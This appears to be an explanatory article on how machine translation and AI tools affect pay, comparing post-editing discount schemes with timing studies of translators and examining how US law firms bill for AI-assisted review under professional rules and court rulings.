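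When software approves the easy sentences, a word rate that was acceptable for the whole text is too low for the sentences left for the post-editor, because they take longer per word to correct. Suppose a post-editor corrects 10,000 words in ten hours, spending three hours on 6,000 easy words and seven on 4,000 hard ones. At €0.06 a word, the job pays €600, or €60 an hour. If software approves the easy words, the post-editor is paid only for the hard ones and earns €240 for seven hours, or about €34 an hour.

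The same problem may arise as language models do more of the checking. A proposal in the *Proceedings of the 26th Annual Conference* of the European Association for Machine Translation (2026) would combine assessments from several large language models to decide whether a translation can be published without human post-editing. The models check for major and critical errors, so post-editors would receive the texts flagged as likely to contain them.

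### Who pays for a poor draft

The table compares the schemes on a 1,000-word text. Correcting a good draft takes the translator 60 minutes and changes 15% of it, while correcting a poor one takes 90 minutes and changes 35%. The timed test uses the neutral discount for a good draft. For average time to edit, the agency expects a good draft and splits the gain equally with the translator. The edit-distance rates come from Girletti and Lefer's class.

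| Scheme | When both sides know the price | Pay, good draft | Pay, poor draft | Hourly earnings, poor draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timed test, 50% discount | before | €50 | €50 | €33 |
| Flat 40% discount | before | €60 | €60 | €40 |
| Fixed match band, 70% of the rate | before | €70 | €70 | €47 |
| Average time to edit, 25% discount | before | €75 | €75 | €50 |
| Hourly rate of €50 | after | €50 | €75 | €50 |
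| Edit distance | after | €40 | €80 | €53 |

The amounts depend on the rates chosen, but a poor draft raises the translator's pay under the two schemes that settle the price after the work is done. It also raises a rate based on a quality estimate if the software recognises that the draft is poor. The other schemes don't pay more for a poor draft.

A client can avoid the choice by buying machine translation and post-editing from the same company. RB Rail, which is building a railway through the Baltic states, did this in a 2023 tender, *Implementation and maintenance of a Machine Translation solution, and post-editing services*. Bids could earn up to 40 of 100 points for the quality of the machine's output and up to 6 for the price of post-editing. The supplier had to provide the translation engine and, on request, full post-editing, at prices that could not rise during the contract of up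 to three years. If the engine was bad, the supplier would have to spend more time on corrections without raising its prices. It could still pass this risk to its freelancers by paying them a flat rate per word.

### What freelancers receive

Girletti and Lefer surveyed freelancers about the payment schemes they encounter, collecting 176 valid responses in Belgium in the summer of 2024 and 194 in Switzerland between October 2024 and January 2025. About half of the respondents in each country offered post-editing. In Switzerland, 76 of 94 respondents considered hourly pay the best method for this work, an even larger share than in Belgium.

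Swiss freelancers were more likely to get it, mainly because more of them did post-editing for direct clients. Belgian freelancers did most of theirs for agencies, which usually paid by the word:

| Freelancers and clients | Usual basis for post-editing | Average rates (number of freelancers) |
|---|---|---|
| Belgian, agencies | source word: 63 of 79 cases | €0.06 a word (40); €33 an hour (7) |
| Belgian, direct clients | source word: 6 of 9 | €0.07 a word (7); €30 an hour (1) |
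| Swiss, agencies | source word: 11 of 28; hour: 10 of 28 | €0.24 a word (6); €53 an hour (6) |
| Swiss, direct clients | hour: 44 of 62 | €0.11 a word (2); €99 an hour (25) |

Several of these averages rest on very few people. The Swiss agency rates cover only agencies based in Switzerland, and one of the six freelancers paid by the word reported €0.94. Without that answer, the average would be about €0.10. The figure for Belgian agencies is more reliable. It is about 40% below their average translation rate, and the gap does not seem to come from a different mix of languages. *Survey on rates, pricing methods, and income satisfaction* (Girletti and Lefer, 2025), a more detailed report on Belgium, lists agency rates of €0.05 for post-editing and €0.09 for translation from English into French, and €0.06 and €0.10 from Dutch into French.

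At the Belgian averages, a freelancer must correct more than 550 words an hour to earn more from the word rate than from the hourly rate. The threshold is often higher because agencies discounted the word rate for translation memory matches in 64 of 79 post-editing cases (81%), compared with 72% of translation cases.

The survey does not give the weights, but the illustrative grid shows how the two discounts can combine. The 10,000-word job comes to 6,300 weighted words, which pay €630 at the translation rate and €378 at €0.06. At the lower rate, the agency discounts the 6,000 words with matches twice, once for the memory and once for the machine, even if the translator works only from the memory's suggestion. If the agency applied the €0.06 rate only to the 4,000 new words and kept the translation rate for the matches, the job would pay €470.

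Girletti and Lefer conclude that freelancers object to low rates more than to the pricing method. This fits their results for translation, where over 70% of Belgian respondents were satisfied with payment by the word, but only about half of 47 respondents were satisfied with it for post-editing. Respondents were unhappy with the rate in 48% of post-editing cases with agencies, compared with 34% for translation. Only 21% were satisfied with their income from post-editing for agencies, the lowest figure in the Belgian survey. Translators who had left the profession did not answer, so actual dissatisfaction may be higher.

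Some freelancers avoid the discount by using machine translation on their own. About 40% of the Belgian respondents had at least occasionally used it on a job and charged the standard translation rate without telling the client. Others answered "never" but said they consulted machine translation for ideas or for single sentences, which they did not regard as post-editing.

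## Whether translation discounts match the time saved

Researchers have timed translators with and without machine drafts, so one can check whether the usual discounts are neutral. A 40% discount is neutral only if the translator works 1.67 times as fast as before, because each word then takes 60% of the old time. More generally:

**neutral discount = 1 − old speed / new speed**

A 25% discount requires working 1.33 times as fast, and a 50% discount twice as fast.

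### Fuzzy matches and early machine drafts

Early results conflicted. *Is machine translation post-editing worth the effort?* (Koponen, 2016) describes a test at the software company Autodesk in which twelve professional translators worked 74% faster on average with machine drafts. At that speed, a 43% discount would have left their hourly earnings unchanged. Two other studies, one of trainees and one of people with no experience of post-editing, found no significant gain in speed.

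Parra Escartín and Arcedillo timed their ten translators working with both memory matches and machine drafts as they translated the software guide, about 7,000 words, from English into Spanish. Where the memory had no match, they translated half of the segments from scratch and corrected machine translations of the other half. The machine translation system was rule-based, a type that is now obsolete, but the company had spent over three years adapting it to this client. The results exclude two translators, one who left too many errors and one who had switched on predictive text.

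| Segment | Words per hour | Average gain in speed | Neutral share of the word rate | Usual share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 2,461 | 127% | 44% | 10% |
| 95–99% match | 1,477 | 66% | 60% | 30% |
| 85–94% match | 1,923 | 77% | 57% | 50% |
| 75–84% match | 1,297 | 23% | 82% | 70% |
| Machine translation | 1,329 | 24% | 81% | 60–75% |
| Translation from scratch | 1,099 | – | 100% | 100% |

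The usual shares come from the illustrative grid and, for machine translation, from the typical flat discounts of 25 to 40%. All are below the neutral share, and the gap is widest for exact matches. Under the grid, the pay for checking 2,000 words of exact matches covered 24 minutes, but these translators would have needed 49 minutes.

The 95–99% matches were slower to edit than the 85–94% matches, even though they get a larger discount in pricing grids. Most of the 95–99% matches needed changes only to formatting codes, which took longer than expected. There were only 21 such segments, so the exact figure is unreliable.

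The apparent gain in speed also depends on the baseline. The company's usual reference speed for translation was 313 to 375 words an hour. Compared with 375, working from machine drafts appears about 250% faster, ten times the real gain. Acolad's assumed translation speed could overstate the gain in the same way.

Parra Escartín and Arcedillo, in *Living on the edge*, used the same data to find out how bad a draft can be before it slows the translator down. They scored each draft against the translator's final version, much as Phrase does. Drafts that scored at least 75% saved time. Those between 70 and 75% took slightly longer than translating from scratch, and those below 70% took much longer. This fits the custom of giving no discount on translation memory matches below 75%.

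They also compared segments that needed the same amount of editing. When a segment needed no changes, seven of the eight translators worked faster on exact matches than on machine output. The same seven were faster on 75–84% matches than on machine drafts with similar scores. An agency that pays the same rate for unchanged machine output as for an exact match therefore pays too little for the checking.

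### Neural systems, languages and people

Neural systems, which learn to translate from many examples, have since replaced the rule-based ones. Their output is more fluent, but that does not necessarily save time.

In *Neural Machine Translation Quality and Post-Editing Performance*, Zouhar, Tamchyna and colleagues (2021) had 15 professionals produce Czech translations of eight English documents, including news, a lease and an audit report. Of the 15 versions of each document, 13 had drafts from different neural systems, one had a finished human translation, and one had no draft. Another 17 professionals revised the results.

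Translating from scratch took 6.0 seconds a word. Editing drafts took less time for seven of the 13 systems and more for the other six, ranging from 4.1 to 8.3 seconds. The average was about 5.8 seconds, which makes the neutral discount 3%. With Google's drafts it was 25%. For a 40% discount to be neutral, editing would have had to take 3.6 seconds a word, and only the human translation was that quick to edit, at 3.2 seconds. Zouhar and colleagues concluded that translating from scratch was not significantly slower than post-editing. Some of the differences between systems may be differences between editors, because only one person edited each version of a document.

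*DivEMT* (Sarti, Bisazza and colleagues, 2022) found gains in all six languages it tested, but their size varied widely. Eighteen professionals, three for each language, worked on the same 112 short English texts. They translated some from scratch and corrected machine drafts of the others, produced by Google Translate or the freely available mBART-50.

| Target language | Gain in speed, Google | Neutral discount, Google | Gain in speed, mBART-50 | Neutral discount, mBART-50 |
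|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch | 119% | 54% | 61% | 38% |
| Italian | 96% | 49% | 95% | 49% |
| Arabic | 84% | 46% | 10% | 9% |
| Ukrainian | 71% | 42% | 14% | 12% |
| Turkish | 34% | 25% | 12% | 11% |
| Vietnamese | 32% | 24% | 23% | 19% |

With Google's drafts, a 40% discount would have raised hourly earnings by 31% for the Dutch translators and lowered them by 21% for the Vietnamese translators. With mBART-50's drafts, only the Italian translators would have earned more per hour.

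The number of corrections does not explain these differences. Translators left only about 3% of Google's sentences unchanged in both Ukrainian and Vietnamese, yet the gain in Ukrainian was more than twice as large. With three people per language, individual habits may account for part of this. Translators' impressions are not a safe guide either, since four of the 18 thought post-editing was slower even though all of them had worked faster. Sarti and colleagues paid the full rate for every word because nobody knew beforehand how useful the drafts would be, and buyers who set a flat discount don't know this either.

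### Commercial jobs

*Is post-editing really faster than human translation?* (Terribile, 2023) analysed the records of TranslateMedia, a language company, from January 2019 to mid-June 2021. The records cover 90 million words, 879 freelancers and 11 language pairs, and most of the texts were marketing material. Post-editing was 66% faster than translation on average, so a 40% discount would leave hourly earnings unchanged. Belgian agencies take almost exactly that discount.

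But some of the gain may come from easier texts, because the company's managers chose which jobs to post-edit and tended to choose well-structured, repetitive ones. The second linguists who revised the finished work were also 38% faster on post-edited jobs, which would make sense if those texts were easier.

The average also conceals large differences between languages. The gain was 130% from English into French, while post-editing into Swedish was 7% slower than translating. The table shows what the middle half of jobs would pay per hour at the average Belgian agency rates of €0.10 a word for translation and €0.06 for post-editing:

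| From English into | Translation, words per hour | Pay per hour | Post-editing, words per hour | Pay per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | 320–680 | €32–68 | 800–1,610 | €48–97 |
| German | 310–750 | €31–75 | 480–1,310 | €29–79 |
| Finnish | 470–910 | €47–91 | 490–980 | €29–59 |
| Portuguese | 330–710 | €33–71 | 390–750 | €23–45 |
| Polish | 270–870 | €27–87 | 290–860 | €17–52 |
| Swedish | 780–2,080 | €78–208 | 550–2,070 | €33–124 |
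| All 11 pairs | 330–820 | €33–82 | 530–1,440 | €32–86 |

Across all language pairs combined, the discount hardly changes hourly pay. But it raises pay for French and cuts it by more than a third for Finnish, Polish and Swedish at the lower end of the range.

### Language models

*Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (Merali, 2024) describes an experiment in which 300 professional translators worked from English into Spanish, Hindi or Arabic. Most had access to one of 13 large language models, and a small control group had no AI. Those with a model used it themselves instead of receiving a draft from a buyer. Translators earned a bonus for high-quality work.

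The average task took 601 seconds without AI and 414 with it, a saving of 31%. A 40% discount would therefore have lowered hourly earnings by 13%. The saving is uncertain because the control group completed only about 110 of the 1,500 tasks. Merali's standard error implies a range of roughly 15 to 48%.

Stronger models saved more time. Each tenfold increase in the computing power used to train the model reduced task time by 12%. If that trend holds, a model trained with ten times the computing power of a typical one in the experiment would save about 40% instead of 31%. Today's models are much stronger than those of 2024, so the saving may well have grown. But the gains went mostly to people who were slow without AI. Each tenfold increase cut their time by 21%, compared with 5% for the faster half. If agencies raise the discount as the average saving grows, their fastest translators will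 lose the most.

Later studies also suggest that machine drafts have improved. *Extending CREAMT* (2025) reports that professional literary translators spent significantly less time correcting a language model's drafts than translating from scratch. In *Machine Translation and Post-Editing* (2026), translators made about 8 edits per 100 words of machine output, compared with 21 in the Spanish experiment of 2015, though the texts were different. A group of language technology experts made over ten more edits per 100 words than the translators did, so payment by edit distance would have paid them more for the same text.

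Language models now revise some machine-translated drafts. In *AI Post-Editing in Production*, Nunziatini and Speroni (2026) evaluated a system at the language company Welocalize in which the model uses style guides to improve the translation. They ran automatic metrics on 71,262 segments in ten languages, and 60 professional translators assessed a sample.

Even a draft with few errors takes time, because someone still has to read it. In 2015 the exact matches needed only about 4 edits per 100 words, but took 44% as long as translating from scratch. In the Czech experiment, editing a finished human translation took 53% as long. So even a very good draft saved only about half the time. The saving could grow if post-editors came to trust the machine more. TranslateMedia's revisers, who worked on post-edited texts that another professional had already checked, typically revised 1,990 to 5,540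 words an hour.

### Why an average hides losses

Two 1,000-word texts might each take two hours to translate from scratch, at 500 words an hour. If a machine drafts both, the translator might correct the easier draft at 1,500 words an hour and the harder one at 400. At €0.06 a word, each job pays €60. The translator then earns €90 an hour on the easier draft, which takes 40 minutes, and €24 an hour on the harder one, which takes two and a half hours.

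The two texts together now take three hours and ten minutes instead of four hours, so the neutral discount is 21%. But a buyer who averages the two speeds gets 950 words an hour, a gain of 90%, and would think a 47% discount was neutral. The average gives both texts the same weight, although the translator spends far more time on the hard one. Average translation speeds have the same bias, which may partly cancel out in Terribile's comparison.

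A few very fast jobs can also distort the average. In Terribile's data, post-editing from English into Polish was 18% faster than translation, but one job had a recorded speed of 9,721 words an hour, which is almost certainly an error. With outliers removed from both groups, including the 11% of post-editing jobs that were unusually fast, post-editing was 4% slower than translation. At any discount, a freelancer with an ordinary mix of Polish jobs would have earned less per hour from post-editing than from translation.

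The time saved varies as much between translators as between texts. For the eight translators in the 2015 experiment, the neutral discount on machine output, which leaves hourly earnings unchanged, ranged from −1% to 36%. A 25% discount would have raised hourly earnings for two translators and lowered earnings for the other six. A 40% discount would have lowered earnings for all eight.

A translator paid by the word bears these losses. *Beyond words* (Palmer, 2026), an article for the Institute of Translation and Interpreting, says that when post-editing takes longer than the rate covers, translators must either work the extra time unpaid or lower the quality and take the professional risk.

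### Typing, reading and work outside the editor

A machine draft mainly saves typing. Zouhar and colleagues recorded how long people paused between opening a segment and making their first change. The pause averaged 0.7 seconds a word without a draft and about 1.2 seconds with one, because there was more to read and judge. The remaining time fell from 5.3 to 4.7 seconds a word. The pause is an imperfect measure of thinking, because it includes reading and people also think while they type.

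This helps explain why the number of edits is a poor measure of time. Terribile found only a moderate correlation between post-editing speed and the share of machine output changed (−0.37, where −1 would be a perfect negative correlation). The correlation weakened to −0.19 when the count included edits to translation memory matches. Parra Escartín and Arcedillo had found correlations above 0.9, but they compared averages for four kinds of segment, which hides the variation within each kind. Terribile has since urged agencies not to pay by edit distance.

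Most of these figures also leave out work done outside the translation program. Parra Escartín and Arcedillo list reading instructions, managing files, researching terms, asking questions, rereading the finished text and writing to project managers. TranslateMedia's program deleted every period of more than two minutes without activity, which removed long searches for a term as well as breaks.

The machine does little to shorten most of these tasks. If they take up a share r of a translator's working time, and the machine saves a share e of the time spent in the program, the total saving is:

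**t = e × (1 − r)**

If a quarter of the work happens outside the program, TranslateMedia's average time saving of 40% falls to 30% overall. At a 40% discount, a translator who used to earn €50 an hour would then earn about €43.

### Required daily output

The EU Translation Centre sets daily targets of up to 10 pages for translation and 15 for full post-editing, which implies that post-editing is 1.5 times as fast. With Google's drafts, the translators in *DivEMT* beat that ratio in four of six languages. Matching it in the Czech experiment would have required a pace of 4.0 seconds a word, and translators were slightly slower than that even with the best machine draft.

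Fifteen pages in eight hours, at about 250 words a page, is about 470 words an hour. Most of TranslateMedia's post-editing jobs were faster than that, counting only the time the translator spent working in the program. Many Polish and Portuguese jobs were slower. Slator quotes a post-editing trainer, Enrico Antonio Mion, who works at 700 words an hour.

In its tender, the Centre also assumed that a full-time linguist could translate 500 pages or post-edit 800 in six months. Over about 125 working days, that is 4 or 6.4 pages a day, less than half the daily targets. Those targets may therefore describe a full day of uninterrupted work that few people could repeat for months. In May 2026 the Translation Centre (2026) invited bids for legal translation "with or without full post-editing" as a single service. If it also pays a single price, bidders will have to guess how much of the work will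 come with a usable draft.

Koponen cites a higher figure, 5,000 words a day, as a commonly quoted output for post-editing. Compared with 2,500 to 3,000 words a day for translation, this would justify a discount of 40 to 50%. But that output depends on experienced post-editors, a machine adapted to the subject and perhaps a source text edited to suit the machine. One translator quoted by Slator complained of jobs priced at 10,000 words an hour. Terribile estimates that even a fast reader could get through no more than 9,900 words an hour when reading both the original and the translation.

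### The size of present discounts

A discount of 25 to 30%, the lower end of the usual range, roughly matches the time saved on an average job in TranslateMedia's records when work outside the program is included. It is too high for language pairs in which the machine saves little time. It also leaves the translator with no share of the gain. To keep half of a 30% saving, a translator could accept a discount of at most 15%.

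A 40% discount is harder to justify. If a quarter of the work happens outside the program, translators have to correct drafts 2.1 times as fast as they translate from scratch to keep their hourly earnings. English–French translators at TranslateMedia and the Dutch translators with Google's drafts reached that speed, but the overall average fell short in every study, including Merali's. Newer systems may have closed some of the gap. An agency should still time its own translators on its own texts, with and without the machine, before taking 40%.

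## Legal review and the billable hour

When a law firm bills by the hour, a faster review should reduce the bill without the client having to estimate how much time the machine saves, as a translation buyer must when setting a discount. But the client relies on the firm to record its hours honestly, and the firm can raise its hourly rate.

### How firms produce and bill a review

In a lawsuit, each side usually has to hand over relevant documents, so lawyers read emails and files to decide which ones qualify. In a business deal, they read contracts to find terms that could harm their client. Software can now do the first pass of both jobs, sorting documents by likely relevance or comparing a contract with the client's preferred terms and suggesting changes. Junior lawyers, called associates, check the results. A partner, who usually owns a share of the firm, decides the difficult points.

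Large law firms earn much of their profit by charging clients more for associates' hours than those hours cost the firm. HRD's *AI is threatening to disrupt this profession's pay*, an article based on Financial Times reporting, calls this the leverage model and lists research, document review and contract assessment among the tasks the model depends on. AI speeds up these tasks.

Most clients pay for a review by the hour. Others pay a price per document or a fixed fee.

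### A ten-hour review done in four hours

Suppose a law firm used to spend ten hours reviewing 500 documents and charged $500 an hour. Software now sets aside 300 irrelevant documents, and the lawyers finish the rest in four hours. If each hour of lawyers' time costs the firm $300 in salaries and overheads, the old fee of $5,000 left a margin of $2,000. The table shows the margin under different terms, first if other paid work fills the six freed hours, and then if the lawyers sit idle and the firm still has to pay them.

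| Terms | Fee | Client saves | Margin on the review, freed hours filled | Margin, freed hours idle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hourly rate stays at $500 | $2,000 | $3,000 | $800 | −$1,000 |
| Hourly rate rises 7.3% to $536.50 | $2,146 | $2,854 | $946 | −$854 |
| Hourly rate rises to $800 | $3,200 | $1,800 | $2,000 | $200 |
| $10 for each of the 200 documents read | $2,000 | $3,000 | $800 | −$1,000 |
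| $10 for each of the 500 documents | $5,000 | $0 | $3,800 | $2,000 |
| Fixed fee stays at $5,000 | $5,000 | $0 | $3,800 | $2,000 |

If the rate stays at $200, the firm can still earn its old $2,000 by selling the six freed hours to other clients for $1,200. A firm without enough other work to fill those hours earns less than before. Such a firm can also employ fewer associates. Clifford Chance, a large international firm, cited AI when it announced job cuts, according to Axios' *AI threatens Big Law's talent pipeline* (2026).

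A rate of $800 an hour restores the $2,000 margin on the review alone and still saves the client $1,800. To keep the whole $5,000, the firm would have to charge $1,250 an hour, which is hard to defend even though the client would pay no more than before. Thomson Reuters' *2026 Report on the State of the US Legal Market* (2026) expresses doubt that clients are ready to pay $2,000 an hour for an associate, even if the work used to take ten hours.

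If the firm charges per document, its earnings depend on which documents it can bill for. If it bills only for those its lawyers read, it may be left with the hard ones at the old price, like post-editors when software approves the easy sentences. If the remaining 200 documents took five hours instead of four, the firm would earn $400 an hour.

The single rate of $500 also leaves out the mix of associate and partner time. Suppose it was the average of eight associate hours at $400 and two partner hours at $900, for a bill of $5,000. If AI cuts the associates' time to two hours and the partner still needs two, the bill falls to $2,600. The client saves 48%, although the work takes 60% less time. The average price of an hour rises from $500 to $650 without any change in rates, because the partner now accounts for half the hours instead of a fifth.

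### How much time AI saves lawyers

Many of the figures in this debate are illustrations or guesses. Thomson Reuters gives a hypothetical example of a brief that once took ten hours and might now take five or less. The company sells legal AI tools, so it benefits if firms believe that large savings are available. *Law firms should bill fewer hours when AI cuts time* (Thyagarajan, 2026) reports that Amitabh Lal Das, the chief legal officer of Hyundai Motor India, said AI could do an associate's seven-hour task in ten minutes. That would be a saving of 98%, not counting the time needed to check the answer.

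Controlled experiments have found smaller savings. In *Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz (2023) randomly assigned law students to do realistic legal tasks with or without GPT-4. Graders did not know which students had used it. GPT-4 reduced the time needed to write a client memo by about 12% and to draft a contract by about 32%. Quality improved only slightly, and not on every task.

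*AI-Powered Lawyering* (Schwarcz et al., 2025) repeated the test with two newer tools: o1-preview, an OpenAI model that reasons before answering, and Vincent AI, which bases its answers on legal sources it retrieves. Productivity rose significantly on five of six tasks, by 34 to 140% with o1-preview and by 38 to 115% with Vincent AI. A 34% gain corresponds to a time saving of at most 25%, and a 140% gain to at most 58%, with smaller savings if some of the gain came from better work. Some of the students who used o1-preview also handed in invented material, which a lawyer would have to find and remove.

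Both experiments used students, who may save more or less time than practising lawyers, and neither covered the review of thousands of documents. The models tested were much weaker than today's. The 60% saving in the worked example is therefore plausible for some tasks in 2026, but these experiments do not establish it as an average.

Higher rates can offset the savings from faster work. HRD cites figures from Persuit, a legal technology company, showing that the largest US firms charge an average of $798 for an associate's hour, 33% more than in 2023. With that increase, the bill stays the same if the work takes 25% less time. For a ten-hour review that used to cost $5,000, the new bill would be about $4,520 if AI saved 32% of the time, and about $5,850 if it saved 12%. Rates would have risen somewhat without AI too, so the client may still be paying less than it would have without the technology,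 but it can't tell that from the invoice.

### What the professional rules allow

US lawyers may charge only a reasonable fee. The American Bar Association (ABA) publishes model rules and opinions on how to apply them, but each state sets its own binding rules. In July 2024, the ABA's Formal Opinion 512 applied the model rules to generative AI. Under the opinion, lawyers who bill by the hour "must bill for their actual time". A lawyer who spends 15 minutes entering information into an AI tool and then checks the resulting draft may charge for the 15 minutes and for the checking. In the worked example, the firm may bill four hours but not ten.

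This rule limits the hours a firm can bill, but not its hourly rate. A firm may still raise its rate to $800 if the client agrees and the fee is reasonable. The ethics committee of the State Bar of Texas also concluded in February 2025 that lawyers can't charge for time that AI saved them, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI, Billing Emerge as Crossroads for Texas Law Firms and Clients* (2026). The article describes guidance in California and New Jersey as similar.

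Flat fees are more controversial. Under Opinion 512, if AI makes a task much faster, it may be unreasonable to charge the same flat fee as before. The firm in the example could have to lower its $5,000 fee even if the client was happy to pay it. LLRX's *Artificial Intelligence, ABA Formal Opinion 512 And Access To Justice* accepts the rule for hourly billing, since a fee must follow the contract, but argues that the ABA got flat fees wrong. Josten (2025) makes much the same criticism in *Is ABA Formal Opinion 512 off the mark?*, on Thomson Reuters' website.

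Virginia has taken the opposite view. Its Supreme Court approved the Virginia State Bar's *Legal Ethics Opinion 1901* (2025) on 24 November 2025, with immediate effect. Under this opinion, it is not automatically unreasonable to charge the same non-hourly fee for work done with AI as for work done without it. Time is only one factor in deciding whether a fee is reasonable. Others include the difficulty of the work, the skill it requires, the usual local price and the result. The Bar argues that using AI well may require more skill, because the lawyer has to know when to rely on it and how to find its errors.

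The $5,000 fee could therefore be acceptable in Virginia, but the firm would still have to justify it by the other factors. It would also have to explain the basis of the fee to the client, especially if AI had greatly reduced the working time. Virginia lawyers who bill by the hour can still charge only for the time they actually work.

The ABA's opinion gives firms less reason to buy the technology, because a firm that works faster has to lower both its hourly bill and its fixed fee, although competition from faster firms may still push it to buy. Virginia's opinion lets the firm keep some of the gain, on the expectation that the market will bring prices down over time. That works best for clients who can compare offers, such as a large company that can ask several firms for a price. Someone who needs a will or a divorce may not know that the work has become faster, so the ABA's rule gives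 that person more protection.

Opinion 512 treats software that a firm uses in its general practice as overhead, which the firm's fees should already cover. When an outside provider charges for use on a particular client's matter, the firm may generally pass on the actual cost if it told the client beforehand. It may not charge clients for the time its lawyers spend learning a tool they will use regularly.

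Greg Lambert of the law firm Jackson Walker estimated that firms pay $50 to $350 a month per lawyer for AI tools, Bloomberg Government reports. For a lawyer who bills 150 hours a month, even $350 comes to $2.33 an hour, or less than $10 for the four-hour review. Subscriptions alone therefore can't justify a large increase in rates, though firms also spend money on training and on connecting the tools to other systems. AZA Law, a Houston litigation firm, treats its AI costs as a kind of overhead for now.

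Parties can also dispute the cost of a tool after a case. In the review *AI and Legal Costs*, the English barrister Lee (2026) asks who should pay for an AI subscription that cost £1,488. If a lawyer uses a subscription for many clients, charging the full price to one client or to the losing opponent makes that person pay for other clients' use.

### Fee disputes in court

Judges often examine a legal bill because the losing side must pay some or all of the winner's costs. In these cases, the person objecting may never have hired the firm or agreed to its rates.

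In the Canadian case *Cass v. 1410088 Ontario Inc.* (2018), a woman lost a claim over a fall and objected to the defendant's legal costs, including $900 for research. Justice Whitten wrote that if the lawyers had used AI, "no doubt counsel's preparation time would have been significantly reduced." Whitten capped the costs and cut the starting figure for the defence's expenses by $11,404.08, according to Law Times' *Judge says AI could have been used*.

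AI does not explain the whole cut, because the judge also objected to other parts of the bill. According to passages of the ruling reproduced by CAN-TECH Law, the judge thought an experienced lawyer should already know this area of law and questioned why an unnamed person had billed for research. In *Drummond v. Cadillac Fairview*, decided the same year, another judge of the same court allowed a charge for computer-assisted research.

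In a 2024 New York case, the Cuddy Law Firm asked for $113,485 in fees after winning two cases for the mother of a child with special needs. The firm used ChatGPT as a "cross-check" on its requested hourly rates, Legal Dive reports. Judge Paul Engelmayer called this "utterly and unusually unpersuasive" and awarded just over $53,000, according to Bloomberg Law's *Lawyers Use ChatGPT to Add Up Fees, Judge Faults Their Math*. The ruling rejected a chatbot's output as evidence of market rates but did not decide what a lawyer may charge for work done with AI.

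The Tenth Circuit, a federal appeals court in Denver, addressed that question more directly in November 2026, when it refused to reduce the $115,000 in legal fees that Flux Drive had to pay its opponent. Flux Drive had asked for a reduction because the opponent's law firm, Brownstein Hyatt Farber Schreck, had used AI. *Krävde AI-rabatt på advokatnotan* (Colliander, 2026), a Swedish report based on Reuters, says the court placed the burden of proof on the party that wanted the discount.

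There is a good argument for this result. If Brownstein billed only the hours it worked, any time that AI saved had already lowered the bill, and a further cut would have counted the saving twice. But the objecting party has the burden of proving that the firm billed too many hours for work done with AI, which is hard because the firm holds most of the evidence. Even the firm may not know how long the work would have taken without AI. One senior partner asked 9fin, a financial news service, "How should I know how much time I didn't spend doing something?"

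These rulings mean that a lawyer can face an objection either for using AI and still charging too much or for failing to use it and taking too long. They do not amount to a general AI discount.

### Rates and client demands in 2026

Hourly billing still dominates. In 2025, Thomson Reuters found that 90% of the legal spending in its billing data was under standard hourly arrangements, and there has been little sign of rapid change since. Companies say they want law firms to propose prices that reflect AI's efficiency. Law firms reply that clients convert every offer back into an hourly rate. A client who knows that a review takes four hours will see a fixed fee of $5,000 as $1,250 an hour.

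The average US law firm in the Thomson Reuters data raised its rates by 7.3% in 2025, more than twice the rate of inflation, and its profits grew by 13%. Wells Fargo's figures for the largest firms, cited by Bloomberg Government, show a rate increase of more than 10%. Thomson Reuters' *Law firm rates in 2026* (2025) shows that rates were already rising two or three times as fast as inflation in the 2010s, long before generative AI.

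The profits do not prove that firms are keeping the gains from AI either. Billable hours at the average firm rose by 1.9% in 2025, mainly because trade disputes and new government policies created more legal work. If AI saved many hours, this extra work more than replaced them. Clients also found a simpler way to save money. They moved work from the 100 largest firms, where the average lawyer's standard rate exceeded $1,000 an hour, to firms that charged around $600. That lowers the hourly rate by 40%, a larger percentage than GPT-4 cut from the time spent on any task in the 2023 experiment.

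Some of the time AI saves may not lower a client's bill because the client was not paying for it. Firms often write off part of the time that associates record. Thomson Reuters puts the average share they collect for associates' work at 85.6%, so the client pays for about 8.6 of every ten associate hours. If AI removes the other 1.4 hours, the firm saves time and the bill stays the same, even if rates do not rise.

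Two senior managers at Norton Rose Fulbright, an international law firm, told Bloomberg Government that the firm bills the hours worked and that "if AI saves time, that savings passes to the client." But they also said they expect lawyers to spend the saved time on more valuable work, for other clients or on the same matter. If the lawyers in the worked example spent three of their six freed hours on further analysis of the same matter, the client would save $1,500 instead of $3,000. The analysis may well be worth the money, but the client should have a say in whether to buy it.

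Clients have recently become more demanding. In surveys from 2025 that Thomson Reuters cites, over 80% of senior company lawyers did not require their outside firms to use AI. By September 2026 several large banks were asking for a share of the savings, according to the Financial Times reporting that HRD summarises:

- Citigroup has begun asking firms to bid for work and to explain how much they save through AI. Adam Meshel, its global head of legal, expects the cost of each transaction "to come down significantly" if AI has reduced the hours.
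- Morgan Stanley plans to put most of its external legal work out to competitive bidding by the end of 2026, with alternatives to hourly billing such as fixed fees. Its general counsel, Eric Grossman, called law firms' compensation model "extraordinarily unstable."
- Goldman Sachs has asked firms to disclose how much time AI saves them and expects to share in the savings. This account comes from unnamed people with knowledge of the matter.

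9fin's unnamed sources also say such requests are common among the largest clients. A restructuring partner said questions about AI savings came up in "almost every pitch." Smaller clients, with less bargaining power, may not get the same terms. Gretta Rusanow, who heads Citigroup's advisory services for law firms, has not yet seen a formal, firm-wide move away from hourly billing. She expects fixed fees for routine work and hourly rates for complex work.

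Clients can also do the work themselves. *Law firms' billing model faces disruption as clients turn to AI* (Harris-Davison, 2026) reports that companies increasingly use AI and their own lawyers for legal work. This limits what a law firm can charge for a routine review. If the company's own lawyers could review the 500 documents in four hours at $300 an hour, the work would cost $1,200, less than even the $2,000 the firm would charge at its old rate.

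### Paying for hours or for answers

Clients argue that they should not pay for hours nobody worked, which is hard to dispute under an hourly contract. At $500 an hour, a client whose difficult file took 15 hours instead of ten paid $7,500 instead of $5,000. A firm that charged for those extra hours would be inconsistent if it switched to charging for value when the work took less time.

Lawyers reply that a correct answer is worth the same to the client however quickly it arrives. A review that finds a dangerous clause before the client signs can prevent a loss far larger than the fee, and the client may prefer to have it the same afternoon. Hourly billing also penalises firms for investing in better methods, because those methods reduce the hours they can sell. Some firms therefore argue that each hour is now worth more and should be billed at a higher rate. Thomson Reuters calls this theory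 untested and observes that most firms are not making the case confidently. Firm leaders worry more about proving that their firms are worth their present rates.

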